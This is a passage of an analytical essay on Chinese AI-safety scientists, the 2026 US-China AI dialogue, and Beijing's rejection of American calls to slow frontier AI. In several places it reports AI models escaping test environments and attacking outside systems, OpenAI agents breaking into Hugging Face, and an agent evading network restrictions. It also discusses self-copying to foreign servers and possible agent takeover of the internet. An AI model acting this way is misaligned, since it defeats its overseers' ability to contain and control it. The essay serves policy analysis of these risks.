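In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank widely believed to belong to the Ministry of State Security, cited the report in an essay on relations with the United States. According to AI Safety in China, the think tank warned that loss of control over AI could cause security problems, including nuclear, biological and financial ones, and gave Anthropic's Mythos model as an example. This is good evidence that the scientists' findings reach people who advise the security services. It is weaker evidence that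 top leaders agree with the scientists, since the minister of state security's list of AI risks four months later included threats to the regime.

Xue, Zeng and Brian Tse also tried to influence the series of AI summits that began at Bletchley. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, they and 27 others wrote *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025), a memo for decision-makers. It proposed that a core group of leading countries and AI companies discuss the risks of the most advanced systems, while a wider group of countries discussed AI's benefits. The Paris organisers instead spread their agenda across subjects such as work and culture, and the agenda of the next summit, in New Delhi, was also broad.

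### Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio in Paris

Fu and Bengio shared a panel in Paris just before the summit. The BBC reported that Fu thanked Bengio for his "very, very long" report and said she had not finished reading the Chinese translation. She regretted that relations between China and the United States were getting worse just as the science was advancing.

Fu and Bengio disagreed mainly over open-source models. Fu thought that letting everyone see how a model works was the best way to prevent harm, and noted that most large American companies do not allow this. Bengio replied that criminals can also misuse open models, but he conceded that outsiders could find safety problems in DeepSeek's open model more easily than in ChatGPT.

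Both had a point, because they were describing different dangers. Openness helps researchers find hidden flaws, but it doesn't help a government stop people from using a model to make a pathogen. The Beijing statement's red line on weapons is about that kind of misuse. Fu had signed the statement, yet in Paris she defended openness, the practice that makes this red line hardest to enforce.

### Whether the scientists serve Beijing's diplomacy

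Critics suspect that the signatories' work abroad mainly serves the state, and a good deal of evidence supports this. Singer and colleagues found that the government seems to have backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in international discussions. Fu's defence of open models also suits Chinese industry.

Chinese experts also tend to combine warnings about AI with arguments against American restrictions. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who is not a known signatory, wants China and the United States to share information about incidents and testing methods. But according to AI Safety in China, she also says AI security should not become an excuse for restricting open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. Kimmel cites a Chinese state media article accusing the United States of mixing up AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Famous scientists who call for cooperation abroad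 make that accusation more persuasive, whether or not they intend to.

The scientists' defenders can reply that a state may use experts for propaganda and still learn from them. This happened in the Soviet Union. In 1983 Velikhov and others founded a committee of scientists whose public campaign against President Reagan's planned missile shield suited the Soviet leadership. The same circle also advised Moscow that it did not need to build a similar system because cheaper countermeasures would be enough, which went against the interests of powerful Soviet weapons designers.

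Johnston found something similar among Chinese diplomats. In the 1990s China sent officials to a new Asian security forum, partly to keep it from turning against China. Some of these officials came to believe such meetings were useful and argued for them at home.

The AI experts also show signs of independence. The summit memo proposed a core group of a few advanced countries, whereas Beijing usually wants every country included. Xue and Zeng are listed as co-authors, although Velasco and colleagues warn that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every recommendation. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed the superintelligence statement, which goes well beyond official policy.

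Singer and colleagues also think the founders of CnAISDA are genuinely worried about catastrophic risks and may be influencing the leadership. Their evidence for the influence is a speech by Xi that can be explained at least as well in other ways. The charge that the government supports this work for diplomatic reasons is therefore probably right, but it does not show that officials ignore what the scientists tell them.

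Like China, the United States gets something other than safety from these talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former officials who see the talks as a way for the US government to learn about China's progress and weaknesses.

### The government talks of 2026

Official talks on AI between the US and China stopped after the 2024 meeting and resumed in 2026. When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed to start an official AI dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". The Chinese foreign ministry said only that AI should contribute to human progress and the common good, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*.

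The IDAIS London statement had focused on non-state actors a month earlier. But Anthropic had also restricted its Mythos model that April because of its hacking abilities, which would have alarmed both governments even if no scientists had met. Bessent's aim is awkward for China because many Chinese models are open-weight.

Shortly before the first round, China's science minister, Yin Hejun, met Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, at a G20 meeting in North Carolina (Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*). Xue chairs the AI governance committee of Yin's ministry, so this is the most likely point at which a signatory's advice could have entered the talks, though there is no public evidence that it did.

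The first formal round took place in New York on 20 September, as part of trade talks. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and met Bessent and the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer. Xinhua's *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026) names only these three people and contains only one sentence about AI. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the commerce ministry later confirmed that the dialogue was part of the economic and trade mechanism. That probably makes it harder for the signatories to take part, because their best connections are to the science ministry and foreign policy circles.

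#### The incident channel

Xi made a state visit to Washington a few days later. The two governments announced a regular AI dialogue, with another exchange due in November, and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials had announced plans for the channel before the leaders met. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

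The White House called the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Trump's administration uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, so the American name does not imply that the two sides are negotiating over the systems that Yao wants to prohibit.

The channel is the part of the talks closest to what Chinese experts had asked for. In May, Xiao proposed a way for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents, and Cai proposed crisis communication and early warning. Officials could well have heard the idea from Fu's centre, but they could equally have copied the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, which American experts often mention.

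The governments also have not said who will staff the channel, which incidents they must report, or what the other side should do after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If a Chinese model copied itself to a rented server in Virginia, the Chinese government might decide that this was too minor to report, or might not know about it, because no Chinese rule specifically requires companies to tell the government about self-copying. A Beijing red line with an agreed test would give both governments a threshold for reporting.

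#### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином* (2026) reported that Trump said afterwards they had agreed to work out joint guardrails for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that they discussed superintelligence without defining it. Joint guardrails are compatible with Trump's opposition to global rules if he wants an arrangement with China alone. It is unclear what the guardrails would forbid.

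Bessent gave the most specific account the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions using AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. In the same interview he called the American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A week later neither government had explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

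The table compares the subjects that officials have described with the five Beijing red lines.

| Subject | Who described it | Closest Beijing red line |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping powerful models from non-state actors | Bessent, May | Weapons and cyberattacks, but the aim is to limit who gets a model, not what it can do |
| Warnings about AI incidents | Both governments, September | None |
| Checks on advanced systems before release | Bessent, November | None directly, though the signatories wanted tests to enforce all five |
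| Human authority over important decisions | Bessent, November | Power seeking, loosely |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Bessent, November | None |

Most of these details come from one American official. EconoTimes pointed out that China's public summary of the dialogue did not list pre-release checks or human authority over decisions, so it is unclear whether Beijing had agreed to discuss them. Neither government's public account includes self-copying, self-improvement or deception.

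The governments have not published full lists of their delegations, so a signatory could have attended as an adviser or briefed He beforehand. CISS, Fu's centre, has urged both governments to move quickly and argues that they are beginning to agree that AI safety is important. If the governments start to negotiate pre-release checks, He's trade officials will need people who can judge whether a test for dangerous abilities works. Many of the Chinese experts with that skill are at institutions such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, which employ several of the signatories.

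## Security, growth and the 2026 calls to slow AI development

In September 2026 the heads of three American AI companies called for slower progress on frontier models. Their proposal was closer to what some of the signatories had asked for than to anything in Chinese policy. Zeng Yi had signed the 2023 pause letter, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang had signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence. China's foreign ministry responded by complaining about fear-mongering. If these signatories' views had taken hold among China's leaders, Beijing might have welcomed the idea or at least asked for details.

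### From Amodei's essay to the Washington summit

On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a long essay urging AI companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable, to gain one or two years to put safeguards in place. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed within hours, though not to quite the same thing. According to *三大CEO呼吁AI“降速” 安全与发展的平衡之道* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), Amodei stressed self-restraint, while Altman kept the option of speeding up. Amodei's reasons included recursive self-improvement and the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He thought a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months.

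Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, report that Anthropic's CEO warned that America and everyone else would be in "grave danger" if China took the lead in AI. He wanted Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but he accepted that slowing AI development worldwide would require China's cooperation.

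The replies came quickly:

- On 13 September President Trump played down the idea, saying that America was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". The Global Times, a state-run Chinese newspaper, attacked Amodei's essay in an editorial the same day. State Security Minister Chen Yixin also published his own essay on AI risks.
- On 14 September the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered a question about Amodei. He said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).
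- On 24 September, before his talks with Xi Jinping, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too.
- During the visit Xi called for joint efforts to prevent the misuse of AI and said that "AI must be kept under human control".

Channing Lee recounts the summit in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), published by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American group that works on technological competition with China. The two governments agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, but neither promised to slow AI development.

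### What Beijing refused

Amodei was in effect asking China to help slow frontier AI while American chip controls kept the country behind. Even a Chinese government very worried about superintelligence might have refused. Critics cited by 观察者网 objected that a slowdown benefits the leading companies and holds back those trying to catch up. In The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia says China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms, and calls AI a "core sovereignty capability". Lim (2026) argues in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Beijing wants an equal role in setting international standards.

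Trump made the opposite complaint. Lee quotes him calling efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China. He and the Chinese critics could both be right about different versions of the proposal, since a slowdown that bound only American companies would let Chinese ones catch up, while one that bound everybody as chip controls continued would keep the Chinese companies where they were. Both sides were judging the idea by its effect on their relative position, whereas the signatories' main argument is about a danger to everyone.

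By the time Guo spoke, Trump had already rejected the idea, so China could have looked responsible by supporting it, with little risk of having to slow its own companies. Chinese officials probably didn't want a slowdown. They may have been unwilling to praise an essay that described their country as a danger, which would explain Guo's tone, but they could still have proposed a slowdown on their own terms, for instance through the United Nations, and there is no sign that they did.

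Xi's remark in Washington is compatible with any speed of development. A company can give its operators a working off switch and still train the next model as fast as its chips allow. Lee also points out that Xi did not say whose control he meant.

Beijing's answer matters to the American debate because of a common argument, which the journalist Thompson (2026) sets out in *How China Thinks About AI*: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't do so unless China does, and China won't. Guo's reply seems to support the claim that China won't slow down, but it shows only that China rejected an American proposal that came with chip controls.

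### The signatories in September

Tang Jie of Zhipu, who signed the Venice statement and the Global Call, had the clearest public record that month. Five days after Amodei cited recursive self-improvement as a reason to slow AI development, Tang announced that his company already had the smallest version of it.

It is unclear whether Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng, Xue Lan, Huang Tiejun or Fu Ying commented publicly on the American calls. Zeng had said in February that it would be better to "slow down a bit", and in November the report he co-led recommended caution about superintelligence. Xue had avoided a direct answer when the People's Daily asked him in July whether a pause could work.

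Huang signed the pause letter, and in a mid-2025 interview he credited it with delaying GPT-5. Logogram calls this implausible, because OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime. In the same interview, however, Huang said he would rather speed up defences than slow capabilities. He has also called for as much investment in dealing with risks as in development, though he doubted this was realistic. By 2026, the signatories' support for a slower pace may therefore have been weaker than their names on the earlier statements suggest.

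### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen's essay appeared in the CAC's magazine the day after Amodei published his, probably too soon to be a reply. Lee calls Chen's essay an unusually comprehensive public account from China's security apparatus.

The first risk in Chen's essay is political. He wrote that more than 500 million people were using Chinese AI products by June 2026, and that hostile forces could now mass-produce fake videos, rumours and automated comments at little cost. He worried that a convincing fabrication about a senior leader could spread quickly and set off unrest.

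Chen's second risk is cyberattacks. He named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a new stage in which attacks are fully automatic and AI fights AI. This is the closest he comes to a Beijing red line, but he worries that some countries and organisations could use such models against Chinese infrastructure. His third risk is espionage, including leaks by Chinese users who feed sensitive information into foreign AI products. The fourth is foreign monopoly, by which he means export controls, trade blacklists and closed models that hold other countries back.

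Chen then turns to social order, writing that the law is not keeping up with biased algorithms, poisoned data and unclear liability. He ends with war, citing Iran's conflict with the United States and Israel and arguing that whoever uses algorithms to see, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield.

Loss of control is not one of the six, and Catherine Thorbecke points out in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Chen doesn't mention human extinction either. Lee summarizes Chen's remedies as stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring of risks, and more homegrown technology. Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, highlighted a passage tying all this to the national security reforms in the current five-year plan. None of these remedies requires slowing AI development, and developing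 more technology at home requires speeding it up.

Twelve days earlier, on 1 September, Wang Lihong, a deputy director of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, had given a rather different list, naming five risks at a press conference. State television covered it in 央视新闻's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026).

| Order | Chen Yixin, 13 September | Wang Lihong, 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Political security: rumours, deepfakes, hostile propaganda | Unreliable and opaque models |
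| 2 | Automated cyberattacks | A leap in abilities, with a risk of "extreme" loss of control |
| 3 | Espionage and data leaks | AI agents with extensive permissions |
| 4 | Foreign monopoly and technology controls | Misuse, including illegal content and dangerous biology; job losses |
| 5 | Strain on law and social order | Foreign "technological hegemony" |
| 6 | Changes in warfare | |

Wang Lihong, an official at a powerful regulator, explained that frontier models had recently escaped from test environments during safety evaluations and attacked real systems outside. This is the kind of risk the scientists warn about, and Wang listed it second. But Chen, who is far more senior, left it out of his list in the regulator's magazine. The difference may partly reflect their jobs, since a minister in charge of counter-espionage will naturally write about enemies.

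Wang Lihong's fifth risk includes a complaint that certain countries fabricate test reports to discredit other countries' models. This could also cause trouble for the signatories, who want red lines that countries can verify and an international audit of national rules. Officials who suspect foreign testers of fabricating results are unlikely to let them decide whether a Chinese model has crossed a red line.

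### AI Plus and the demand for speed

The State Council's AI Plus campaign aims for adoption of AI agents and new kinds of smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. According to Lee, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) and the MIIT are central to carrying out the campaign. Local officials have their own reasons to build computing centres and show that people are using AI.

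These targets are for how widely people use AI, not how capable it becomes. China could in principle pursue them with models it already has, so slowing frontier development wouldn't necessarily stop the campaign and might give slower industries time to adopt the technology. But better models make adoption easier, and officials who have to show rising adoption will probably resist any new check that delays a product.

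The targets also cover agents, which worry the CAC. If a rule required every developer to show that its agents couldn't copy themselves or take permissions their operators had refused, it would delay products that the NDRC and the MIIT are supposed to spread.

Lee divides the bureaucracy into bodies that want control, such as the Ministry of State Security and the CAC, and bodies that want speed, such as the NDRC and the MIIT. The division isn't strict, as the MIIT, for example, helped issue the rules on labelling AI-generated content. Still, it shows why a proposal to slow frontier training would struggle to find a sponsor. The bodies that favour restrictions mostly want them on content and data, and the bodies closest to industry want fewer delays.

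### Companies and the armed forces

Chinese companies have little reason to sponsor such a proposal either. A chatbot that gives a politically sensitive answer can endanger its developer's business now, whereas a catastrophe may never happen. Lee thinks this makes it hard for companies to give catastrophic risk much priority. jacquesthibs has the impression that the companies have begun to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If so, their managers would take self-improving models seriously as products but find warnings about uncontrollable ones far-fetched. Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

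A Chinese chief executive would also find it hard to do what Amodei did. Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate*, explains that founders leave the largest questions about AI to the state. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek rarely gives interviews. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappeared from public view for five years after he criticised financial regulators. More recently, the authorities stopped executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while investigating its sale to Meta, which they eventually blocked. A founder who publicly told the government to slow down one of its main economic programmes would take a considerable risk, so the absence of such calls reveals little about what founders believe.

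The People's Liberation Army has discussed "intelligentization", the use of AI throughout warfare, for more than a decade, and the government's 2019 defence white paper made it a formal objective. Lee finds little evidence in the army's public doctrine that anyone wants restraint. China's diplomats are more cautious. In September Sun Lei, China's deputy UN representative, urged governments to be careful with military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race, The Straits Times reported. Such appeals are compatible with China wanting better weapons for its own army.

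### Scientists with other priorities

Some senior Chinese scientists think AI has more urgent problems than superintelligence. Zhang Bo, who helped set up AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, has argued for years that current systems are unreliable, opaque and hard to control, and that these faults cause harm long before machines become highly intelligent. At a conference in Wuzhen in 2022, he said people had expected to lose control of robots only when their intelligence approached that of humans, but "we have already lost control" while machines were still rudimentary. He meant that neural networks behave in ways their makers can't fully direct. His main examples of harm were biased algorithms and deepfakes, and at the time he dismissed the risk that people would misuse AI to create weapons.

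According to Logogram, Zhang Bo has also warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops a subjective consciousness. But he believes that a machine that obeyed people completely could not become truly intelligent. If he is right, developers of very capable systems will find it hard to give the convincing demonstration of safety that the Beijing statement demands. Zhang is chief scientist at RealAI, which sells AI security products, so his attention to present-day faults suits the company's business.

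Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, takes the extreme risks seriously but wants safety to keep pace with capability. He calls this the "AI-45° Law", after the 45-degree line that progress should follow on a graph of capability against safety. The two have no common unit, so the law is more a slogan than a formula, but it would be quite strict if taken seriously. If safety work is behind, as Zhou often complains, developers would have to hold capabilities back until it caught up, unless they could greatly speed up safety research. His laboratory is trying to speed it up by producing a large amount of safety research.

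Another doubt is whether today's models are good enough to be dangerous. 观察者网 contrasted Amodei's prediction about the internet with the performance of xAI's Grok 4.7, which gave up on tasks too early. But the same article cites Meta research in which changes to the software around a model sharply reduced its failures, so this weakness may not last.

Many ordinary people find the warnings remote and distinctly Western, according to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), which reprints an article by Lily Kuo of the New York Times. On this view, the Chinese state could simply switch off a rogue system, shut down the internet and arrest those responsible.

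The signatories have answers to most of this. The red line on self-copying exists because shutting a system down works only if somebody notices in time and the system is still on machines within reach. A Chinese internet blackout would not stop a copy on a server in Virginia, and it would do little about an open-weight model that people abroad had already downloaded. On timing, Zeng told the Security Council in 2023 that the risk of extinction existed in the short term as well as the long term, and in July Xue ranked loss of control above misuse.

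Events since Zhang Bo's speech in Wuzhen have also strengthened their case. Both American and Chinese models got out of test environments in the summer of 2026, and in its 2025 tests the Shanghai laboratory could not rule out that most models needed extra safeguards against biological and chemical misuse. None of this shows that superintelligence is close, but it is now much harder to argue that loss of control and weapons are problems for a later generation.

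### What academics can say

Chinese academics can warn that AI may escape human control, since Xi has done so himself. Criticising the state's own use of AI is more dangerous. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, objected in 2019 to facial recognition in Beijing's subway. More recently she warned that a proposed national online identity system would greatly expand the state's control over people's lives. According to Yaqiu Wang, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account, and state media attacked her. Yao, Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang, whose fears about AI the state partly shares, also work at Tsinghua and have had no visible trouble over their warnings.

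Censors have also removed articles that urged the government to allow foreign AI tools or warned of falling quality in creative work. Complaints about scams and lost jobs pass censorship more easily, especially when writers present them as contributing to responsible governance. Chinese articles about foreign safety research have similar gaps. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examined Chinese coverage of four well-known Western essays, including an earlier one by Amodei. Chinese writers summarised the dangers credibly and with some urgency, but they often avoided discussing competition with America and the Party's control of AI.

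These limits make silence hard to interpret. A scientist who says nothing about slowing down may agree with the government, may be cautious, or may be arguing for a slowdown in an internal report. Experts have the most freedom before the leadership settles on a view, and on 14 September the foreign ministry came close to settling the official view of American calls for a slowdown. Silence after that date is therefore weaker evidence of a scientist's views than silence in August. Xue's evasive answer in July is slightly more informative for the same reason, although he was speaking to the Party's own newspaper.

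Experts' statements can also mislead. Logogram thinks it plausible that some experts talk about AI safety largely to join an international class of far-sighted scientists, especially those who came to the subject recently and have little to add. That suspicion is reasonable for some people on the longer lists, but it doesn't fit Huang, who was writing about superhuman machines in 2015.

Public opinion is also hard to interpret. In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69% of Chinese respondents said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. Yaqiu Wang warns against taking these results at face value, because the state suppresses many of the arguments against AI and has dismantled the organisations that might have made them. An official looking at the survey would still see no public demand to slow down.

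State media still raised the question of pace after the foreign ministry's reply. On 1 October the People's Daily website carried an article from Science and Technology Daily, a state newspaper, which asked in its headline whether AI development needed to slow down after repeated loss-of-control incidents. The article opened with OpenAI's decision to pause training its latest model after an agent had got around network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. Asking the question did not commit the editors to an answer, but they would not have asked it if they had thought the subject was forbidden.

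### Who has authority over frontier risk

Lee accepts that China has a community worried about frontier AI, including scientists at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and academics who sign international statements, but thinks the security bodies and economic ministries have much more power inside the state. The government's response in September supports that judgement. The foreign ministry rejected the American calls, the security minister wanted more domestic technology, and no ministry publicly argued for a slower pace.

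In the article that The Straits Times carried on 14 September, Reuters draws nearly the opposite lesson from China's preparations. It concludes that the authorities regard AI escaping human oversight as "serious enough to plan for", citing the CAC's frameworks, Xi's July speech and the guidelines on agents. It adds that Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments and envisage independent researchers auditing open models. Unlike Anthropic, however, China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

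Lee is right that the scientists' own institutions are weak, but the division into camps obscures the presence of their concern inside the CAC, which Lee puts on the side of control. Wang Lihong, who warned of "extreme" loss of control, works there. The CAC also supervises the committee behind the AI Safety Governance Framework. The Carnegie Endowment describes that framework's second version as an account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risk. Experts therefore seem to have a powerful regulator's attention on this subject. But the CAC treats loss of control much like other online dangers, as something to monitor, intercept and block, and slowing model training is not part of its usual work.

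The scientists' lack of authority therefore hinders some proposals more than others. The CAC could add a test for self-copying to a standard on agents without changing its role much. But it would have to challenge the NDRC and the MIIT to limit how fast companies improve their models, and it could expect little help from a security minister who wants China to have more advanced technology of its own.

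Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, argues that AI safety has to become a domestic priority in China rather than a foreign demand, as climate change did from the late 2000s. He thinks Chinese policymakers now sincerely believe climate change is dangerous, because they are making an enormous effort to move away from coal, which China has in abundance. But clean energy also reduced China's need for imported oil and gas and gave it a huge industry. Slowing frontier AI would bring no comparable reward while American companies kept going. A serious accident caused by a Chinese model inside China would probably do more to change officials' minds than another American appeal, much as the outcry over delivery riders helped bring about the rules on algorithms.
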